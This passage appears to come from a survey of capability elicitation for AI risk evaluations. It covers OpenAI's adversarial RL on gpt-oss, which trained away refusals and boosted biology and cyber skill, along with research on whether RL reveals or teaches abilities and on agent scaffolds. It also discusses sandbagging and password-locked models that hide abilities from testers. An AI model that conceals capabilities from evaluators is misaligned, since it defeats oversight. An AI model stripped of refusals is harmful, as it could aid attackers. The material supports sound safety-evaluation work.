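*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) later supported part of this caution. It found that researchers can make models that resist RL elicitation, and that training on demonstrations restored the models' performance.

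## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss with search and coding tools

Unlike researchers working with a password-locked model, a developer preparing to release a real one does not know how much ability training should bring out. OpenAI was in this position in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, open-weight language models that anyone can download and alter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used RL to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the larger model. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

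### Why published weights force the question

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month by the paper's count. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

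Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can train those refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore propose *malicious fine-tuning*, in which the developer plays the attacker and trains the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. Despite the name, their main method is RL. Whether the training reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one doesn't matter when estimating possible harm, because an attacker could do either.

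OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the attacker could spend a sum of the same order as the original run. OpenAI left estimates of the actual cost of such an attack for later work.

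Wallace and colleagues covered biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model's ability in that area to be far from a worrying level. The model had already trained on many software and research tasks, so they also expected little gain from more training.

### Two training runs

Both runs started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and used the same RL software as OpenAI's own reasoning models. The original model had already had a lot of RL, and Wallace and colleagues expected particular skills to improve rather than general ability.

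OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, which follows instructions without refusing harmful requests, by adding a stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI reports the helpful-only model's scores separately, which helps distinguish what the model could already do from what further training added.

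For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning and web searches, because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises biology scores. The training data combined public and internal biology questions with browsing tasks from Deep Research, an OpenAI search product. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The grader could check each answer against the known error.

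For cybersecurity, the researchers gave the model a computer terminal with standard security tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. They kept the professional challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a public benchmark, to decide when to stop training. The model could browse the web here too, so it could have looked up the solutions. To prevent this, the researchers blocked every site they could find with solutions, any page containing a challenge's hidden string, and most pages naming a challenge. They saw no cheating.

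Wallace and colleagues compared the trained models with o3. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. These models got no extra training and, in OpenAI's own tests, no browser. To estimate roughly what a browser might add, the team tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

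### Biology scores

The trained model did best on written questions about biology and worst on finding faults in experiments:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts; below o3; within noise of the three open-weight models |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers that need practical experience | 80% (experts' most common answer); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two baselines; one point above o3; level with Kimi K2 |
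| ProtocolQA | Short answers on faults in published protocols | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both baselines; below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers on faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline; below o3; clearly above the other open-weight models |
| Four tests from SecureBio | Pathogen knowledge, molecular biology, virology and specialist biology | 22% on the virology test (average expert) | On average about level with o3; 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

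The results from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, are the least favorable to OpenAI because they put the trained model about level with o3 rather than below it. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 still scored highest, but Wallace and colleagues report that the trained model scored one point higher. The difference may be because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version, while the card covers the released one.

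Small score differences on these tests are weak evidence of a difference in capability. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has 52 questions, so a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way from the choice of questions alone.

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, but after training it scored above the expert baseline. This is good evidence that RL can remove refusals, which hide an ability much as a password does. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. The specialised data added less, and the model still scored below experts on ProtocolQA even after training on a dataset designed for that kind of task.

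OpenAI also had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. The extra computation did not help. Voting can correct errors that only a few copies make, but not errors that most of them share.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. Yet once the researchers had removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues suggest that putting biology data back may therefore give attackers no quick gain. This is weak evidence, because the two models may differ in other ways, and Wallace and colleagues list further training on the filtered documents as something that could improve on their results. Casper and colleagues note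 that other teams have substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering, and conclude that the outcome may depend on how a developer filters the data.

### Why the cybersecurity training added so little

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. Each score is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

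The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. No model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, but OpenAI reports that the released version failed even with hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, which had helped most in biology, helped little here. The original model never refused these tasks. After training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

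They also tested three other ways to improve the score:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They collected successful attempts by a precursor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded the examples so that they were closer to its own way of writing. Neither version helped.
- **Scaffolding.** At each step the model proposed several possible next actions and then chose the best. This produced only a small gain.
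- **More attempts.** They estimated how the score would rise if an attacker kept trying, and found that the gains came slowly.

None of the three added more than four percentage points. For repeated attempts, they fitted the curve

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. (If the attempts were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1.) The fit suggests that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think this would be practical for an attacker searching open-source code on their own machine, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Their argument therefore rests on stealth more than cost, as an attacker with millions of dollars could probably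 afford several hundred attempts at a valuable target.

Supervised fine-tuning and RL both failed to raise the score, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses and the fine-tuning examples came from a stronger model. But those examples covered only challenges the stronger model could solve, and none came from the professional set. The RL data was also narrow, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software.

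The cybersecurity result is better evidence about what more training would add than about what better scaffolding, the software around the model, would add. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the limits on its tools, made formatting errors when calling them and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues see these as failures of general ability as an agent, which had already been trained extensively, and are not surprised that security training did little about them. Under the 2024 cyber template, though, evaluators should keep improving their setup until no spurious failures remain, and it seems that better scaffolding might prevent several of these. The researchers tried only simple scaffolds, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate ones, which keep track of progress and delegate tasks, improved performance.

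### From the scores to the decision to release

Wallace and colleagues leave the final judgement on risk to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the adversarial training. Written as an inability argument, the reasoning is:

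1. OpenAI's training brought out roughly as much ability as a capable attacker could.
2. The trained model scored no higher than o3 overall.
3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High.
4. The tests measure the abilities that matter for causing severe harm.
5. An attacker who modifies gpt-oss will therefore not reach High.

The argument is more secure in cybersecurity than in biology because o3 was further below the High threshold in cybersecurity. In August 2025 OpenAI considered o3 well below that threshold, so the conclusion would hold even if the trained model had matched o3. In biology, METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology the month before it released gpt-oss.

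METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four original biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That made ProtocolQA especially important to the verdict. One outside recommendation was to drop it from the criteria because it captured real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal that no other test did. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, gives some independent support, since o3 also falls below the expert baseline there.

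OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the trained model came to it. Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as holistic, taking into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR pressed OpenAI on this, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

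The size of this margin matters because no experiment can show the most that an attacker could achieve. Let $c_{\text{tested}}$ be the ability that OpenAI's training reached, $c_{\max}$ the most that any attacker in the threat model could reach, and $\tau$ the threshold for High. The tests support $c_{\text{tested}} < \tau$, but a safe release needs $c_{\max} < \tau$, or equivalently

$$c_{\max}-c_{\text{tested}} \;<\; \tau-c_{\text{tested}}.$$

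For the result to support a safety case, any capability that OpenAI failed to elicit must be smaller than gpt-oss's margin below the threshold. There are good reasons to think that the shortfall was modest. OpenAI used its best internal training methods and some datasets that a novice could not have built, and gpt-oss had already received a lot of RL. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, that their tools were basic, and that they did not try to restore the filtered knowledge. OpenAI also warns in the model card that its cybersecurity scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", which makes it hard to read them as a worst case.

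Most of the tests are also proxy tasks that measure particular bottlenecks. Wallace and colleagues treat poor performance on the cyber exercises as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to attack by itself, while accepting that good performance would not prove it dangerous. The zero scores on the cyber ranges fit that reading, but they do not rule out a low success rate. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and a model that could complete a given exercise one time in 20 would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing all 30. The five exercises together make a success rate that high unlikely, although they cannot exclude a rate of around 2%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

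The argument also weakens over time, because OpenAI's estimate covered attackers using methods from about 2025, and people can modify the published weights with methods invented later. If later tests with better methods give a worse result, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model.

### No worse than what is already available

OpenAI also made a relative argument, which does not depend on where it sets the High threshold. If attackers can already download models that are about as dangerous, releasing another adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues treat this argument as more important than it was in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do so little after publishing the weights.

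The evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI's trained version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested in biology, and both it and the released version did significantly better than the others on TroubleshootingBench. The other models came closest when OpenAI compared them with the released version and none of the models had a browser. In that comparison, at least one existing model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests.

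The researchers did not adversarially train the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the claim that it adds little risk. A fairer test would train every model the same way, but the researchers say they did not have the capacity to do that.

The comparison also changed during OpenAI's work. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the adversarially trained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the trained gpt-oss. These releases strengthened the relative argument without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

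The same reasoning can permit a large increase in risk if developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new model may score 2 points higher than the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous capabilities. After ten releases, the best score could be 20 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. As other open-weight models become more capable, showing that a new one is no more dangerous than they are becomes weaker evidence that it is safe.

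A model can also be available without anyone having shown it to be safe. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of widely used open-weight models and found no mention of tests under tampering for Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's baseline therefore came partly from model families whose developers had reported no worst-case tests.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI first tried the method. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

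METR made 17 of them. OpenAI says it adopted nine of these, although METR's own table adds up to eight. METR had marked six as highly urgent:

| METR's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA more thoroughly | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran the models |
| Train on tasks closer to ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published such plots |
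| Define the attacker's money, skill and data | Set out a threat model |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for the anti-refusal model separately |
| Give clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish its thresholds |

METR regards the first five as done and the last as only partly addressed. The changes improved the experiment, particularly the training data for the skill on which the biology verdict depended. OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations: to drop ProtocolQA, to run a further comparison of refusals between open and closed models, and to use stronger scaffolding in all the evaluations. It didn't expect stronger scaffolding to help much because its partial experiments had shown little benefit. Rejecting that recommendation was probably the most consequential of the three decisions, because the model often failed by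 using its tools poorly.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which discouraged proposals for a much larger training effort. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether its thresholds were sensible, and attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed were out of scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

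METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, but says its conclusions did not change.

### What remains unsolved for open-weight releases

As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They examined the documentation of ten popular language model families, each from a different organisation and released between January and October 2025, and found tests under tampering only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, and the survey does not cover later releases.

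Casper and colleagues argue that there is still no standard way to do this kind of testing. Results can change with the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and trying every combination is impractical. Nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary for a thorough test and which are redundant. Researchers also measure the attacker's effort in different ways (words of training text, training steps, computing or labour), so one developer's worst case is hard to compare with another's.

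The range of attacks is another problem. Most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, but an attacker can also merge a model with others, remove parts of it or interfere with its internal computations. Casper and colleagues want tests that cover all of these, and they suspect that some simple modifications could make a model much more capable than its developer has advertised. They warn that without common tests, developers may miss serious risks or add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose.

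Browsing may let a model look up biological knowledge it lacks. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. They know of no direct test that compares such a model, equipped with search, to one that already knows the subject on complex real-world tasks. An expert usually searches better than a novice, and the same may be true of models, but until someone tests this, a developer cannot assume that missing knowledge will hinder an attacker.

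Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who are unsure of their estimates release a model in stages. A company could first give a limited group access, watch how people try to misuse or modify the model, and revise its safeguards before publishing the weights. None of the developers in their survey reported having done this.

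## Whether reinforcement learning reveals an ability or teaches it

A model that solves a task only after RL may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it during training. The difference didn't matter for gpt-oss, because attackers can train that model themselves, but it does matter for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where most users can only send prompts. If the training taught the model something new, its score afterwards overstates what those users could get it to do. If the training revealed an existing ability, a user might find it too, with a better prompt or by trying often enough, and the developer has to explain why earlier tests missed it.

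Failure is easier to interpret than success. A long RL run can bring out an existing ability or teach a new one, so failure after a long run is stronger evidence of inability than failure after a short one, provided that RL had some successes to reinforce.

Researchers have mostly studied this question by giving the model many attempts at a problem before RL. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts before RL and nearly every time afterward, RL has made a rare success common, which researchers call *sharpening*. If it still fails after a very large number of attempts before RL but succeeds afterward, RL may have taught it something.

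### Counting successes over many attempts

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the problems. The tester doesn't know $p$. Putting the observed success rate into the formula seems natural, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives too low a figure on average. The paper's own estimator avoids the bias. The tester makes $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ successes and calculates

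$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$, without repeats, are all failures. Its expected value is exactly $(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts and the tester wants pass@10. The estimator gives

$$1-\binom{97}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} = 1-\frac{90\cdot 89\cdot 88}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98} \approx 0.273,$$

while the simpler formula gives $1-0.97^{10}\approx 0.263$. So a model that fails 97% of the time still has a better than one-in-four chance of succeeding within ten attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes independent attempts and needs $n$ to be reasonably large relative to $k$. A tester who rewrites the prompt after each failure breaks the first assumption.

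One model can have a much higher pass@1 than another but a much lower pass@100. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, B leads by 50% to 5%. A overtakes B at 14 attempts, and by 100 attempts A scores 99.4% while B still scores 50%.

The measure also works only on questions that a model can't get right by guessing repeatedly. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. This rules out many of the biology tests that developers use.

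### Evidence that RL makes rare successes common

Much of the debate responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, the paper used openly available models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other teams had trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, with no worked examples.

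The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the starting models with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a harder set, one trained model was nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt but lost its lead with more. The starting model could also solve almost every problem in that set that the trained model solved.

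Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models were reaching correct answers by guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs are harder to get right by luck because they must pass every test.

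RL increased the number of problems that the models nearly always solved, but also the number that they never solved. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash* that RL can make a model's existing successes more reliable while causing it to lose access to other correct solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, but got right after RL. Before RL, the model could already solve each of them within 64 attempts. Most of the gain from a short RL run came from formatting answers correctly. A much longer run of 2,000 further steps did improve the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy from 30% to 41% under a grader that ignored formatting.

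### Sharpening a model without training it

If RL only makes a model's better answers more common, a tester might get the same effect by sampling the model's outputs differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with no training, grader or set of problems to learn from.

Karan and Du sample each complete answer $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is the model's probability of writing that answer and $\alpha=4$. This favours answers that were already likely. It differs from lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes each next token more predictable. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One starts with the word "first" and has probability 0.4, and the other two start with "second" and have probability 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling chooses the first word using the total probabilities, 0.4 for "first" and 0.6 for "second", so with the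 same exponent it produces "second" 84% of the time. Sampling from $p(y)^4$ uses the probabilities of whole answers and produces "first" 61% of the time. Using whole answers can help with reasoning, where a promising first step may lead only to poor continuations.

A computer can't list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities, so the method approximates them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
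2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The program replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$
where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of producing $y'$ by rewriting $y$.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another block.

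The final output is one answer, but on the mathematics problems the method generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO training on mathematics. The table gives the percentage correct on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA) for two of their three models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
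|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Sampling from $p^4$ | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen model, sampling came close to RL on mathematics and science and beat it on programming. Sampling's huge lead on programming for Phi is due more to a poor RL run than to sampling itself, since RL barely improved the model's mathematics and damaged its programming. Low temperature alone gave 19 of the 25 points that the full sampling method added to Qwen's mathematics score, so a tester should try lowering the temperature first, as it takes little compute.

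As the number of attempts increased, the sampling method continued to outperform GRPO on mathematics and eventually matched the untrained model, so sampling did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve.

This method is a poor substitute for RL when a model may be sandbagging. It strengthens whatever the model is already likely to write, and a password-locked model without its password is likely to write weak answers. RL uses a grader's scores to train the model away from those answers. Karan and Du tested ordinary models on self-contained questions, so their results don't show how well the method works on sandbagging models or on long tasks with tools.

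### Evidence that RL can teach

The clearest evidence that RL teaches an ability comes from Sun and colleagues' experiment with a made-up programming language. After staged RL on 742 puzzles, their model solved all 100 test puzzles, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts before this training. The puzzles are unlikely to have appeared in its earlier training data because the language is artificial, and the sudden rise from nearly zero looks different from the smooth gains that sharpening would produce.

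ProRL (2025) continued RL for much longer than usual and claimed to expand what models can reason about. According to Sun and colleagues, the expansion appeared on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly puzzles built from letters in a grid. Four of ProRL's eight authors later worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which reported findings much less favourable to RL. The two sets of results are compatible if RL usually sharpens existing abilities and teaches new ones only after long training on tasks that the model does badly.

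Neither side can show that a model would fail given unlimited attempts because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. For a safety case, it is more useful to ask how many attempts a success takes and whether an attacker could make that many. By that standard, RL taught Sun's model an ability, even if the model would have solved a puzzle after a million attempts without it.

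### Conflicting results on agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that their result might not hold for agents, which act, see what happens and act again. Four studies from 2026 tested this and got conflicting results.

*KARL* (2026) trained agents to find and use information. After three rounds of RL, the trained model did better in two attempts than the original did in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence that RL taught the model new abilities, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that, because a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen 72% of the time. In the mathematics experiments, the starting models often needed more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

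In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave the agent up to 64 attempts at each question. They also varied $T$, the number of searches allowed in each attempt, and called the combined measure pass@(k,T). They trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight model with SFT on expert examples and another with GRPO, using the same 200 questions. The hardest test questions required two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality.

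With up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of the 100 linked questions, the RL model 81 and the SFT model 73. The RL model did slightly worse than the original with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but moved ahead and extended its lead with more attempts, which is the opposite of what sharpening would produce.

The gain is small, however. The model gained five questions after RL and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training left out, the model gained three questions and lost three. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that RL shifted the model towards strategies it already used occasionally, which makes their claim of new ability harder to defend.

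The comparison with SFT is firmer. The RL model solved nine linked questions that the SFT model missed, and the reverse happened only once. The SFT model also tried far fewer distinct search sequences, about 15 per question over 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model. An evaluator who relies on SFT alone may therefore miss solutions that the original model could find, at least when the demonstrations all follow a similar approach.

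Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, ran the broadest comparison. They tested 14 pairs of models, before and after their developers' full post-training, on three agent benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per task. They gave the models before post-training a light harness, meaning a simple prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. In most cases, these models eventually solved more tasks than their post-trained versions.

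The clearest example was a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated online shopping. Before post-training, it failed 12% of the tasks in all 128 attempts. After post-training, it failed 44% of them in every attempt and solved 26% in every attempt. In larger models, the version from before post-training generally needed fewer attempts to overtake the post-trained version. On the shopping tasks, it did so at about three attempts for the largest Gemma model, but had not done so by 128 attempts for the smallest.

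On a benchmark of tool use, the harness raised the average success rate of eight untrained models within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Without it, a tester could easily have mistaken formatting errors for a lack of ability and then credited RL with teaching the tasks.

These comparisons don't isolate RL, because the developers did not fully disclose their methods, which may also have included SFT. Oh and colleagues therefore ran RL on two puzzle games, starting from a model that had already been through general post-training. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes, training with PPO raised success on one attempt from 21% to 47% but lowered success within 128 attempts from 77% to 55%. FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice, showed the same trade-off. The losses shrank when the researchers raised the temperature during training for problems the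 model kept failing and lowered it for easy ones. With this change, the PPO model solved 70% of the Sokoban puzzles within 128 attempts, still below the 77% solved before RL.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the opposite. On four kinds of agent task, including FrozenLake, their RL-trained models continued to outperform the starting models as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts and the full number of turns, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's FrozenLake score from 62% to 72%. With a quarter of the turns, it lowered the score from 30% to 29%.

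The researchers traced the gain to recovery from mistakes. When both models faced the same situation in FrozenLake, the RL model chose the better next move only 43% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that rose to 66%, and the RL model went on to finish 51% of those games, compared with 39% for the starting model. An agent has many chances to go wrong on a long task, so it will rarely finish unless it can recover. This explains how RL could help on such tasks even if the starting model can make each individual move.

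Zhu and colleagues also calculated that the starting model was far less likely than the RL model to produce the RL model's successful runs in full. The starting model could still succeed through many other runs, so this doesn't show that it would fail.

The two teams used different models and training set-ups, which may explain the disagreement about FrozenLake. Many of Zhu's detailed comparisons also stop at eight attempts, and RL models were often still ahead at that point in Oh's experiments too. Together, the four studies make it plausible that RL can add ability on long tasks, but none shows this as clearly as the artificial puzzles do. The evidence that RL can remove some solutions is stronger.

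### When repeated sampling can replace RL in a test

For a hosted model, sampling the version that users will get is often more informative than RL. Sampling works best on short tasks where a computer can check the answer, guesses rarely pass and the model succeeds at least occasionally. The evaluator should set the $k$ in pass@$k$ to the number of attempts an attacker could make. Pass@$k$ overstates the help the model gives if the attacker can't recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer can run each program to see whether it works, but a novice with 100 versions of a laboratory protocol may have no way to pick out the correct one.

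Sampling can't replace RL if attackers could get the weights, because they could use training to make a rare success reliable. Reliability matters most when each failed attempt takes hours or might alert the target. RL is also the better choice when a model might be sandbagging, since sampling may need an impractical number of attempts to find the hidden ability. On long tasks, evaluators should use both methods because the results for agents are mixed.

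Even when RL is necessary, the evaluator should keep sampling the original model. Training may have left the model unable to solve some tasks it used to solve occasionally, so testing only the trained model could miss an ability that the original had. A cautious evaluator would count a task as solved if any version of the model solved it, including versions saved partway through training.

### Reporting how much training it took

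Yue and colleagues provide a useful model for reporting. They tracked one-attempt and 256-attempt success as RL progressed, and found that the first rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems while the second fell. An evaluator can plot the same two curves on problems kept out of training and report the following alongside them:

- the original model's pass@k, with the value of $k$, the temperature and any harness
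- the number of training problems, steps and attempts before the first success on a held-out problem, and before reliable success
- any demonstrations, hints or partial credit the model received
- how many held-out problems the trained model solved that the original never did, and how many it lost

If an ability appears after a few steps of RL and the original model already showed it within 50 attempts, the training probably revealed it, and users of a hosted model might be able to elicit it too. If the ability appears only after hundreds of steps on closely related tasks, it is more likely that the training taught it. Slow progress doesn't prove this, however, because RL failed to unlock some of the password-locked models even though they still had the ability.

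To help separate the two explanations, the evaluator could run the same training on a model of similar general skill that is known to lack the ability, perhaps because its developer filtered the relevant material from its training data. If that model improves just as quickly, the training can teach the task, and success after RL is only weak evidence that the original model already had the ability.

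## Tools, agent scaffolding and longer runs

A developer can often raise a model's score a lot by changing the software around it, without training the model. A language model only produces text. To run a program or open a web page, it needs other software to read that text, carry out the action and return the result. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. An attacker will use the best scaffold available, so a test that uses a poor one can make a dangerous model look safe.

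### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

Take a capture-the-flag puzzle in which the flag is inside an encrypted message. A typical scaffold handles it like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line, and often asks for a plan.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, for example a short script that counts how often each letter appears.
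3. The scaffold runs the script on an isolated computer and adds the output to the text that the model will read next.
4. The model reads the output, works out a likely key and tries it. If the result is gibberish, the model can see that and try another key.
5. The loop stops when a checker accepts the answer, the model gives up or the run reaches its limit.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as two nested loops. The inner loop allows up to $N$ rounds of action and result. The outer loop runs the task up to $k$ times, clearing the agent's memory between attempts. With $N=20$ and $k=12$, an agent can take up to 240 actions on one task, and a tester can raise either number without changing the model.

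A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many scaffolds use *compaction* for long runs. The model summarizes its earlier work, and the scaffold replaces the full record with that summary. A poor summary can omit a fact the model needs later.

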